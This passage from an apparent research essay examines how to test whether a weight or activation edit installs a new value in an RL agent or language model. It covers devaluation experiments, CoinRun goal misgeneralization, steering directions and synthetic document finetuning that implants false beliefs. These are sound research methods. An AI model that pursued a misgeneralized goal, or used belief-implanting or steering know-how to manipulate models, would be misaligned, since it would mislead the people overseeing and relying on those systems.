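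A gradual decline like the one in the middle column could have other causes, such as an ordinary value that the penalties have only partly lowered. More training with the one-point penalty would show whether this is the cause, because an ordinary value would keep falling until the agent gave up on rings. The agent with a fixed worth would learn that a ring brings a one-point penalty and then stay at 95%.

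Spillover through shared weights is another possible cause, since bigger penalties change the policy more. Making diamonds more valuable while leaving rings alone would help test this. If a diamond is worth 2 points, turning right is worth 1.31 points. The penalty at which the fixed-worth agent is indifferent between the two turns then falls from 2.19 points to 1.38, and at a penalty of 2 points it turns left 18% of the time instead of 61%. This agent weighs rings against diamonds, which an agent with no evaluation would not do.

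If pursuit doesn't drop at any penalty, the result is harder to interpret. A penalty of 4 points would barely affect an agent that values a ring at 100, so steady pursuit shows only that any value the agent places on the ring is large compared with the penalties. Researchers may not be able to raise the penalties far enough to tell whether the agent values the ring at all. Very large penalties can destabilize training, and some training setups cap the size of rewards and penalties at 1, so a penalty of 50 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

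## Whether trained networks have a value system that an edit could join

An agent that keeps pursuing rings at every penalty level may have no value system, in which case no edit can install a value in it. Many networks represent how good outcomes are, but the evidence that these representations affect their behavior is weaker and depends on the kind of network.

### A critic that the policy never consults

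Many reinforcement-learning agents have an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present state. The agent uses the critic only for learning, so installing a value there would not directly change how the agent acts, even though the critic looks like the obvious place for one.

A simple model in *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* shows why. An animal chooses repeatedly between left and right and receives a reward *r* each time. *V* is the critic's estimate of the reward, and *H* is the actor's leaning towards the left. Apart from a term that makes *H* fade over time, the two change after each choice by

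Δ*V* = *α*₁(*r* − *V*)

Δ*H* = *Cα*₂(*r* − *V*)(1 − *P*)

where *C* is 1 for a left choice and −1 for a right one, *P* is the probability the actor gave to the choice it made, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are learning rates. The next choice depends on *H* alone.

Suppose the animal goes left with *P* = 0.5 and earns 1 point when *V* is 0.2. If *α*₂ is 0.4, *H* rises by 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. If someone had set *V* to 5 just before the choice, the animal would have chosen exactly as before. But if it was still learning, the same reward would now be 4 points below *V*, so *H* would fall by 0.4 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the animal would become less likely to choose the side that had just been rewarded.

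In a maze, where each move leads to a new state, the actor learns from the error *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*), where *s* is the old state, *s*′ is the new one and *γ* is the discount. Raising the critic's estimate for squares next to a ring would therefore strengthen moves towards rings, at least until the critic unlearned the edit. The edit would work by training a new policy, so it would do nothing in a frozen agent, where the actor has no access to the critic's output.

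An agent's actor and critic can even differ on where the agent should be. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The critic had also learned the wrong thing, since its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

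The researchers then made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, so an agent that followed the critic should have stopped there or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall.

The cheese-seeking mouse came from the same group and learned by the same method, so an edit to its critic alone could not have changed its behavior. The CoinRun result also means that researchers can't tell whether penalties have lowered the value of rings by reading the critic's estimate for states with rings in them. That estimate could collapse without affecting the policy, so a manipulation check for such an agent has to use its choices.

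### Value while learning and value while choosing

Neuroscientists have debated a similar question about people. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain may often choose without computing values, meaning ratings of every kind of good on one common scale. A consistent preference for A over B doesn't prove such a scale exists. Someone following a rule of thumb can reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of values could produce. They propose instead that the brain learns policies directly, as policy-gradient algorithms do.

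In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that those algorithms do use value, but only while they learn. The total reward from each attempt is a single number, which lets the algorithm compare food with safety and calculate how far to adjust the policy. Once learning is over, the agent no longer needs the number. For example, a policy for rock, paper, scissors might be to play each move a third of the time, which doesn't specify how much a win is worth.

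Both sides of this dispute agree that a policy-gradient agent can act without comparing the worth of its options, and for a devaluation test that matters more than the dispute itself. The test also doesn't require Hayden and Niv's common scale, since even a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could stop choosing A after it made her ill.

A planning agent does use ratings in each choice. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes an agent that separately learns where its actions lead and how much reward each result brings, then combines the two whenever it plans. As with stored predictions, editing the learned reward would install a value, and a devaluation that lowers the same number should remove it.

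An agent that stores a value for every move also uses those values when it acts, although they can be slow to update after the ring is devalued.

Knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to tell which kind of agent a network has become, so researchers have to look inside the particular network. Taufeeque et al. and Bush et al. found that an agent trained without any explicit planning component had learned to plan anyway, using a form of search that works from both ends of the problem. A policy may likewise be able to learn its own ratings of outcomes and use them, whatever its critic does.

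### Cows, torches and bridges

In *Searching for Goals*, Bush looked inside an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million parameters. It trained for a billion steps with the same actor-critic method as the CoinRun agent. Bush hoped that such a varied game had taught the agent to reason about distant goals, and that he could redirect this reasoning toward a goal of his choice.

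He first trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that read information from a network's activations, to predict which of several goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation. In Craftax, what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the best next step obvious. The accuracy of the first probes was therefore no evidence that the agent represents a goal of its own. Steering the agent with the directions the probes found also failed to make it pursue other goals.

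The second attempt changed the weights. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one only for killing cows. A penalty on weight changes kept each copy close to the original. He then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, were enough to make the original agent perform about as well on the new task as the retrained copy. With 50,000 transplanted weights, the agent hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water, depending on which copy the weights came from.

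Bush considers two explanations. The transplanted weights may evaluate how attractive actions are given a goal, in which case the transplant strengthens that evaluation. Or they may strengthen a reflex that certain conditions trigger, such as striking at a cow when one is near. He concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no long-range reasoning to redirect, although he regards the results on evaluation as inconclusive. Each goal also seems to have its own set of weights. Bush found no sign of a common slot that could hold any goal, which Wentworth's proposal requires.

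The failed steering is weaker evidence than the successful transplants, because a goal could be present in a form that linear probes miss, and the network may not use a direction that predicts a goal when it pursues that goal.

No one appears to have devalued a transplanted goal, but these edits suit the test much better than the maze edit, whose target was a marked location. Researchers can place a cow in a separate room, and the agent's own network has to recognize it both there and in the ordinary game. Bush also transplanted weights for two goals at once, so one goal could serve as a control for the other. For example, researchers could penalize contact with cows and check that the agent still makes torches.

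If hunting decreased after the penalties, and spillover through shared weights could not explain the drop, this would suggest that the transplant had strengthened an evaluation of cows rather than a reflex.

One complication is that most of the goals Bush chose were already useful in the game, and the agent had earned a reward the first time it achieved each of them. Killing cows may therefore have been part of the original target. If so, the transplant raised an old value or strengthened an old reflex, and the two arms of the experiment would overlap. The experiment would therefore need to include the original agent's response to penalized cows as a comparison. Another complication is that ordinary training might easily overwrite an edit of only 500 weights.

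### An estimate of success inside a language model

Language models seem more likely than a small game-playing network to contain ratings of outcomes, because they learn from large amounts of human writing about what is good and bad, and many then go through reinforcement learning. It is harder to establish what such ratings do.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found what they call value neurons. They trained a probe on a model's activations to predict the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. The probe could do this with fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, even before the model had written any of its answer.

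They then set the most important 1% of neurons to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across the four layers they tried, and to 1.2% in the worst case. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons left accuracy at 74.6%. The damage was mostly limited to reasoning. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 52.8% on another set of mathematics problems but changed by less than four percentage points on two tests of factual recall.

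This model evidently relies on the neurons for something. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and removing those might disrupt any model. A bigger difficulty for the present question is that the probe measures something like the expected chance of success, while devaluation would change the value placed on success. A student, for example, can be 90% sure of passing an exam that she no longer cares about. An edit that raised the model's estimate of success would be closer to changing a belief than to installing a desire.

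*AI Wellbeing* looks for preferences more directly. It reports that several independent measures of what language models find good or bad for them agree more closely as models get larger, and that the models try to end bad experiences when they can. This is evidence that something rates outcomes and affects behavior. But Hayden and Niv's argument suggests that consistent choices alone don't show whether there is a separate rating that an edit could change.

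### A direction for good and bad outcomes

The most relevant candidate comes from Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*. They trained language models in mazes designed to have no emotional associations, then extracted one direction in the activations for rewarded runs and another for punished runs. The two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding the punishment direction to a model's activations during unrelated tasks made it report negative states, refuse, express uncertainty and backtrack excessively. The same effects appeared in models that had never trained in the mazes. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes use of an existing representation of how well or badly things are going for the model, relative to its goals. (They make no claim that the model experiences anything.)

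An existing representation of this kind would be a natural candidate for an edit to join. But these results come from adding a direction, which shows that the model's behavior can respond to it. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the model depends on such a direction without steering.

The researchers had Qwen3-4B make 15 moves through a text maze in which one tile gave 15 points and another took away 15. At a fixed moment, a wind carried the model to one of the two tiles regardless of its moves. In some runs, a message gave the destination three steps ahead. The researchers subtracted the average activations after bad outcomes from those after good ones to get a good-bad direction.

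To test steering, they measured how far a bad announcement normally moved the model's activations along this direction, then made the same shift in runs without an announcement. This changed 3.8% of the model's actions. Shifts of the same size in eight random directions at right angles to it changed at most 1% each. Larger shifts changed more actions, and a shift six times the natural size changed about half. By the usual standard for activation edits, the direction controls behavior.

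The researchers then removed the good-bad direction. Normally, a model given good news and one given bad news acted differently on 31.3% of moves before the wind. With the direction removed, they still differed on 30.3%. The removal changed 8.2% of individual actions but left the influence of the news almost intact. The announcement also had a much larger effect than the steering, with bad news changing about 41% of actions and good news about 24%, so most of its influence must not have depended on that direction.

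Li and colleagues then trained the model in mazes, following Han and colleagues' method, and repeated the tests. They removed outcome directions at three layers and measured the effect on the gap between the model's responses to good and bad news. Removing them narrowed the gap by about 2% before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, and by 19% after training. The good-bad direction also accounted for 38% of what a statistical model could explain about future reward, up from 3% before training.

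Steering, meanwhile, had become less effective after training, with the natural-sized shift changing only 1.0% of actions, down from 3.8%. The trained model's behavior was more fixed and responded less to the news in general, which may explain the drop. The model had come to rely on the direction more, but steering results alone would have suggested the opposite.

The 19% is a share of a smaller gap, and it comes from one training run. A second run, with a different batch size and schedule, raised the direction's share of the explained future reward to only 9%. The researchers also removed the directions only at the last token before each move, so the model could have recovered the news from earlier text or carried it through other layers. Finally, the model could not change where the wind took it, so its moves were responses to news rather than choices between outcomes.

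A direction like this would also be an unreliable manipulation check. In some runs, the researchers told the model its score change right after the wind. A direction fitted to those runs was much worse at separating good outcomes from bad ones in runs without this announcement. It kept only 24% of its advantage over chance, even though the model had received the same score message in both kinds of run. A lower reading after devaluation might therefore reflect how the model was told about the outcome as well as how much it valued the outcome.

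A test would come closer to measuring value if the model could act to change its situation. In *The Pain Axis*, for example, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) steer a model with a direction that may correspond to a pain-like state and offer it a button that turns the steering off. They then offer increasingly valuable alternatives to pressing the button. In one control, the button secretly does nothing, and in another, the steering uses random directions of the same size. These controls help separate a preference for relief from a general liking for the button or a reaction to any disturbance. Because the design still depends on steering, it would need something like Li and colleagues' removal test to show that the model uses the direction on its own.

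### Edits through a path the agent does not use

An edit can control behavior through a direction that normally contributes almost nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with three hidden neurons. The first copies the input but doesn't connect to the output. The second connects to the output but is always zero. The third copies the input and passes it on, so it alone normally determines the output. With one such set of weights, the output equals the third neuron plus twice the second.

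With an input of 1, the neurons are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in the activations from the run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. This splits the first neuron's difference of 4 equally between those two neurons, so the neurons become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The edit changes the output through a path that the network never uses, while the third neuron still holds a 1. The researcher could mistake this result for evidence that the network stores its input along that direction.

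Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting the edited direction into the part that connects to the output and the part that doesn't. If the connected part hardly varies across ordinary inputs, or if the edit loses its effect without the disconnected part, the path was probably dormant. Other researchers have disputed the group's interpretation of one case in real language models, but the arithmetic of the example is not in doubt.

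Training an edit to be as strong as possible makes the problem worse. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared learned edits with copying a layer's entire state from one run to another, which involves no training. In one test, a small language model judged a movie review. At the last state before the output, editing a single learned direction moved the judgment three times as far as copying the whole state, even though the whole state contains that direction. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's separate parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part contributes 3 and the whole contributes 1, the rest must contribute −2. The learned edit had isolated the part with the strongest effect and left out the parts that normally offset it. When they trained the edit to match the natural effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

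An edit that makes an agent fetch rings could work in the same way. The agent might have a working value system, and the penalties might lower its rating of rings as intended, while the edit drives it to rings through a path that doesn't depend on that rating. The edit would then be a redirected pointer, even though the agent was capable of holding an installed value. Before devaluing anything, researchers should therefore remove the edited direction from the unedited agent and check whether it still fetches red crosses as well as before. If it does, they have little reason to think the edit works through whatever normally makes the agent want things.

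Experimenters should repeat the removal on both copies after devaluation, because the devaluation room is itself a short course of reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' maze training made a model depend on a direction that it had hardly used before, and penalties for touching rings might do the same. A fall in pursuit would then reflect a link between value and action that the edited agent formed in the room.

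## Whether a devaluation learned in one place changes choices made elsewhere

An agent with a working value system could learn in the separate room that rings are bad and still fetch them in the maze, because what it learned doesn't affect its choices there. The nearest thing to a devaluation test on deep reinforcement-learning agents is a series of experiments on local change adaptation, or LoCA. Nobody had edited these agents, so the results can't be used to distinguish an installed value from a redirected pointer, but they do show that it can be hard for an agent to apply a devaluation learned in one place to its choices elsewhere.

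### Two end points and a one-way passage

The setup comes from *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) and is based on tests of planning in people and animals. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The agent earns 4 points for reaching T1, 2 for reaching T2 and none for anything else. It first trains from starting positions all over the environment. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent starts every episode close to T1, beyond a one-way passage that keeps it there. It can learn that T1 now gives a smaller reward, but it never makes a long trip that ends in the reduced reward. Finally, the researchers pause learning, start the agent elsewhere and see where it goes.

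Changing just one reward changes the best choice almost everywhere. One version uses a grid 25 squares long and a discount of 0.97 per step. Before the change, an agent 12 steps from both end points should value T1 at 4 × 0.97¹² = 2.78 and T2 at 2 × 0.97¹² = 1.39. After the change, T1 is worth only 0.69 from there, so the agent should head for T2 instead.

| Phase | LoCA agent | Rat | Edited maze agent |
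|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Learns that T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2 | Learns to press a lever for food | Learns to fetch crosses; an edit then sends it to rings |
| Devaluation | Finds that T1 pays 1 while confined near it | Eats the food away from the lever and falls ill | Touches penalized rings in a separate room |
| Test | Starts anywhere, with learning paused | Gets the lever back, but no food | Starts in a maze with a ring, with its weights frozen and no reward |

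LoCA is only a partial parallel. The area around T1 is part of the test environment, so the agent experiences the last few steps of the route while it learns that the reward there is smaller. LoCA also has no control agent that spends the same time near an unchanged T1. And it requires more than a drop in pursuit, since the agent has to give up T1 and remember that T2 is worth going to.

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, simulated the rat experiment more closely. Their agents learned to leave a T-shaped maze by the left exit, which gave twice as much reward as the right one. The left exit then stopped giving reward. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training mostly switched to the right exit within their first two trials. Agents with 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched less often, much like overtrained rats. But the researchers themselves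 replaced the agent's goal, a picture of the left exit, with a picture of the right one, and the agents went on learning during the test. In this respect LoCA is closer to a devaluation test, because the agent has to revise its own choices from what it experienced near T1.

### The agents that failed

In the 2020 experiments, agents resumed training across the whole environment after their time near T1, and the researchers paused training at intervals to test them. The LoCA regret is the sum of (1 − *f*) × (training steps between tests), where *f* is the share of runs in each test that reach T2. An agent that reaches T2 in every test run scores zero.

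On the grid, a simple planner with a full table of each move's outcome scored zero, even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold. Sarsa(λ), which learns the value of each move without a model of the environment, scored 14,920. The researchers then tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model and held the record on Atari games at the time. The task was to drive an underpowered car either to the top of a hill or to a stop at the bottom. MuZero's best score was 2,240, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), so it adapted faster but still needed retraining. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, received no score because it could not learn the task.

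Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that MuZero's predictions depended too much on its old behavior. On the grid, a model that predicted one step ahead scored 1,680 (lower is better), while one that predicted two steps ahead scored 24,870. A two-step prediction depends on what the agent does on the second step, and this model was trained while the agent nearly always headed for T1. Its prediction for a step towards T2 therefore included turning back. A successor representation has the same weakness, so an agent that relies on one could learn that T1 has become poor and still fail to find a better option.

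Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They classed each agent as adaptive or not by comparing its average reward, over starting positions throughout the environment, with the best possible average. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets, and neither adapted. Both agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the outcome and reward of each action. PlaNet uses the model to search for good actions every time it acts, while Dreamer uses it to generate imagined experience that trains a policy.

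The agents failed because of the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which they keep learning. When the researchers left the buffer alone, old samples of T1 kept its predicted reward too high. When they emptied it and refilled it with random behavior before the second phase, the prediction for T1 became correct, but the predictions for everywhere else became badly wrong because the network no longer had samples from those places to learn from, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A simpler agent, adaptive linear Dyna, passed on the car task. It represents each situation with a few features out of many, so learning about one place hardly affects its predictions about others. A neural-network version failed with every setting the researchers tried.

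Two of the planners that failed on the 2022 version of the grid mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, whereas Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 for its one point. In a ring experiment, an agent that moved back and forth like this would show a large drop in pursuit of the ring. Researchers should therefore record where a copy goes when it doesn't go to the ring, since fetching a diamond instead is much better evidence of a changed evaluation than wandering.

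### Forgetting only near the change

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presented the remedy a year later, changing which samples the buffer discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest sample when it is full. The new buffer drops the oldest sample from the neighborhood of the incoming one, so fresh experience near T1 replaces old experience near T1 without removing experience from elsewhere. To decide what counts as near, the agent first explores at random and trains a network to place two situations close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

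With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and the neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. DreamerV2's predicted reward for T1 fell to about 1, the correct figure. With a large ordinary buffer, the prediction stayed at about 2.5, halfway between the old reward and the new one. With a small ordinary buffer, it fell to 1, but the agent forgot what T2 was worth. On the car task, the new buffer held about 30,000 samples at the end, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

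The result can also depend on when the agents are tested. In a small grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers performed almost optimally for a while after the change, then got worse as their buffers ran out of memories of the other places, so they would have passed a single test run before the decline.

The local buffer has to compare each new sample with every stored one, and the arm task needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, so longer tasks may be harder. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) describes an agent that divides the environment by reward and predicts the reward in each part separately. When the agent detects an unexpected reward, it discards the old samples for that part and updates only the matching predictor. Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer all adapted sooner with this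 method than with the local buffer, including when rewards were noisy. Keeping a separate model for each part took three times the memory and running time, but sharing one model and separating only the reward predictors added almost no memory use or running time.

These results come from older agents, and work on their successors has mostly addressed a different question. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a robot car with a learned world model needed about 10,000 steps to adjust to a change in how the car responded, and about 40,000 to move from simulation to a real car. It leaves changes of reward to future work. *Before We Adapt* (2026) notes that continual learning is still less studied in agents with world models than in agents without them. It therefore seems unknown whether DreamerV3, the successor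 to DreamerV2, would pass LoCA with an ordinary buffer.

### Getting the new worth to the policy

The weights must be frozen for the final test, but a network that is also frozen in the devaluation room cannot store what happens there, except perhaps in a memory that lasts for one episode. Learning therefore has to be on in the room, and for many agents it has to continue for a while afterwards. One planner that failed on the grid had a good model but updated only the value of the square it was on, so the drop in value stayed near T1. Another planner with the same kind of model updated squares chosen at random from the whole grid, and it adapted.

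After the room, the edited agent may therefore need the same replay as an agent that stores a value for every move, or a chance to imagine ordinary mazes. But an imagined trip that ends in a predicted penalty can discourage the agent from taking that route, just as a real trip can. If a weight edit had only redirected the policy, this rehearsal might train the edit away, and the result would look like the loss of an installed value. An agent like PlaNet would give a clearer test. It chooses each action using its predicted rewards, so it has no separate policy to retrain, although searching for every action takes more computing. In Dreamer and other actor-critic agents, the policy acts without using those predictions.

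Rehearsal may also fail to change the policy. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) took DreamerV3 agents that had lost a skill, froze their world models and retrained only the policy on imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the skill in any of three runs. Training the policy to imitate the best imagined trips restored the skill in all three, after 2,000 to 7,500 updates, so the world model still held enough information to relearn it.

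Researchers can locate the failure by reading the agent's predicted reward for a ring in pictures of the maze. If the prediction is still high, the devaluation learned in the room has not carried over to the maze. If the prediction has fallen but the agent still fetches rings, either the lower value has not changed the policy or the edit is bypassing that value. This check is easy to run, but it requires an agent that predicts rewards.

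Another option is to update only the reward predictor, as Alver and colleagues did, while the agent's learned values continue to adjust. This puts less of the network, and perhaps less of the edit, at risk. But updating the wrong part would ruin the test. The robots in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), for example, update only their predictions of how the world moves and keep the reward predictor frozen. Such an agent could adapt to new dynamics but could never learn that rings had become bad.

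### Keeping the edit and the agent's other skills

No experiment appears to have measured how long an edited goal lasts in a reinforcement-learning agent that keeps training. Nijjer's experiments with learned skills suggest the risk. When agents learned a second task without keeping any data from the first, their score on the first fell from 0.96 to between 0 and 0.27. When they learned four tasks and kept all their data, three skills were retained but one dropped to between 0.25 and 0.51, below the pass mark of 0.6. The world model could still distinguish rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task as well as before.

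In an experiment with two tasks, freezing the policy did not preserve performance on the first. The score still fell to 0.07 or less because the representations that fed the policy had changed. An edit could be lost in the same way even if the edited weights stay unchanged. An activation edit is also at risk, since the numbers it changes may come to mean something else. Researchers could use the control copy to detect the loss but not to prevent it.

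Nijjer preserved the skills through regular rehearsal, in which the agent imagined trips from situations in its earlier tasks, scored them with its own predictions and imitated the top quarter. With rehearsal, the agent retained all four skills in all three runs, using about 15% more computing. Imitating real successful episodes took less computing per update but preserved less of the most vulnerable skill, with an average score of 0.68 compared with 0.82 for imagined trips.

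An edited agent could rehearse fetching diamonds in mazes without rings, but it must not rehearse fetching rings, because that would train the behavior under test. Rehearsal can therefore protect the agent's other skills but not the edit. Keeping the devaluation short is probably the best way to protect the edit. Researchers could run the manipulation check every few hundred updates, stop once the devalued copy prefers diamonds to rings, and give the control the same number of updates. Checking this often requires many more test episodes, and stopping this early may leave the agent with only a mild dislike of rings.

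### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Old data is likely to cause more trouble when researchers devalue the original target. An agent that has fetched thousands of red crosses may have stored most of those contacts with a reward of +1, but few or no rewarded contacts with rings. Suppose half of its stored contacts with crosses are old and half come from the room, where each earns −1. A network that learns the average will rate a cross at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If three quarters are old, it will rate a cross at +0.5.

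Rings would then lose much more of their worth than crosses, which could produce a false result. An agent that values rings only as a means to crosses should lose interest in rings after either devaluation. But if the devaluation of crosses only partly worked, the agent may give up rings only when rings are devalued, which is the pattern expected from an installed value.

Discarding all the old data is a crude solution because it can hurt an agent for which nothing has changed. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV3 to control a simulated walker and then halved the strength of its motors. Keeping only the newest 10,000 samples raised its average return after the change from 177 to 323. When nothing had changed, the same rule lowered the return from 936 to 735. The study changed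 how the walker's body worked and not its rewards, so the figures don't carry over directly to devaluation. They suggest, though, that discarding old data could hurt the control copy more than the devalued one. The difference between the copies would then understate the effect of devaluation.

Researchers who devalue a target know which stored rewards are out of date, so they don't need a network to identify them. They can delete the reward from each old contact with the target and keep the rest of the trip, as Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues did for PlaNet and DreamerV2. The agent can still use these trips to learn how to get around, but they no longer affect its estimate of the target's value. Changing the old rewards to −1 would be riskier, because every stored trip to the target would then end in a penalty.

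If researchers also delete the control's old rewards for crosses, the crosses in its room must still give the usual point, or it will learn that they are worth nothing. The remedy also requires the buffer. Someone who edits a published network may have only its weights, and then there are no old rewards to undo the devaluation, but also no old experience to protect the agent's skills.

### Learning during the test

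During LoCA tests, the researchers stop all updates to the weights, the world model and the replay buffer, but an agent could still learn within an episode. Episodes in the arm task lasted 1,000 steps and continued after the arm reached a target, so an agent that received its rewards as input would have had plenty of time to react to them.

The edited agent might notice that nothing happens when it touches a ring, even if it gets no reward and starts with an empty memory. The safest measure is its first turn in each episode, before it has reached anything. If it heads for rings on its first trip but less often on later ones, it is probably learning during the test. However, 200 episodes give only 200 first turns, no matter how long each episode lasts. Researchers could also wipe the memory after every step, but an agent that uses its memory to navigate might then get lost.

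### The unedited agent goes first

Wan and colleagues draw no conclusion about an agent that fails to learn the original task, because its failure after the change could have many causes. The ring experiment needs a similar rule. An edited copy's behavior should be interpreted only if the unedited copy stops pursuing crosses after they are devalued.

Unedited DreamerV2 could not adapt when the value of its original target changed. Suppose someone had edited it in 2022 to pursue a new target, devalued that target and found that the agent still pursued it. They could not have learned anything about the edit from this result, including whether it had redirected a pointer.

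Suppose unedited copies fetch crosses in 90% of test episodes without devaluation and 85% with it, while edited copies fetch rings in 80% of episodes whether or not rings are devalued. The most likely explanation is that devaluation hardly works on this agent. If the unedited copies had instead dropped from 90% to 15%, a redirected pointer would be a serious candidate for explaining why the edited copies kept fetching rings. If only the edited copies stopped fetching their target after devaluation, spillover through shared weights or a fading edit would be a more likely explanation than an installed value.

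When the unedited agent fails, Wan and colleagues' third phase can help explain why. In that phase, they let the agent train everywhere again under the new rewards. If the agent still does badly, it may be unable to learn the new task at all, or its settings may prevent it from adapting to any change. For example, some training algorithms make smaller updates over time, so a fully trained network may barely respond to penalties until researchers raise the learning rate.

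Even if the unedited agent passes, the edit may have damaged the edited copy's ability to learn from the room. Another pair of edited copies can test for this. One is penalized for touching black diamonds, which the edit was not meant to affect, and the other touches them without penalty. If the edited agent stops fetching devalued diamonds but keeps fetching devalued rings, general damage cannot explain why it still fetches the rings.

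Researchers should test the unedited agent first because this requires no edit and could save all the work on the later copies. If the agent fails, they can try local forgetting, separate reward predictors or more rehearsal until it passes, then use the same settings for the edited copies.

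## Devaluing a target by changing what a language model believes

A maze agent has to touch rings to learn that they have become bad, but researchers can tell a language model that its target has become bad. It is harder to get the model to believe what it reads and to check that it does.

Suppose a language model runs errands in a simulated town by reading descriptions of its surroundings and writing its next action. Reinforcement learning has taught it to collect red coupons, which a shop exchanges for goods, and an edit now makes it collect blue ones. Researchers could devalue blue coupons by writing in the prompt that the shop has stopped accepting them. They could also train the model on invented news stories and shop notices about the change, or give it blue coupons at random moments in a separate task and take away a point for each.

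### Telling, training and experience

Here, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true. Prompting a model to believe something takes almost no compute and doesn't change the weights, so it can't weaken a weight edit, but the resulting beliefs tend to be shallow. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tried a persuasive prompt, the best of 20, and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented documents written as though the claim were true. For the finetuning, they used about 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

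Both methods affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The prompted beliefs often collapsed when a second model argued against them, or when the researchers asked for an answer based on common sense. Most trained beliefs survived, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it.

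Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found signs of the same shallowness in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the claim came from the prompt. The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into words. The lens produced words such as "false" and "wrong" as the model processed answers that assumed the claim was true.

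A model like this might leave blue coupons alone because it treats the notice in its prompt as an instruction, or keep collecting them because it doesn't believe the notice. In either case, its behavior would reveal little about how much it values blue coupons.

Sutradhar and Roger's remedy was to train one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a special tag. The model then tended to believe new claims placed in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on a new claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. The beliefs were still weaker under challenge than those of a model trained on documents about a single claim. A devaluation test could use this method to avoid training the model after the edit. Researchers could do all the training first, then edit the model, then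 devalue the target with one line of text. Nobody appears to have tried this on an edited goal.

Letting the model experience the consequences is closest to making a rat ill. It may also change behavior that telling the model about the consequences does not. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks after seeing it, by watching someone else receive them, or by hearing that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the first two groups still reacted, but the people who had only heard about the shocks did not. However, penalties can also change a policy directly through shared weights, without changing any value.

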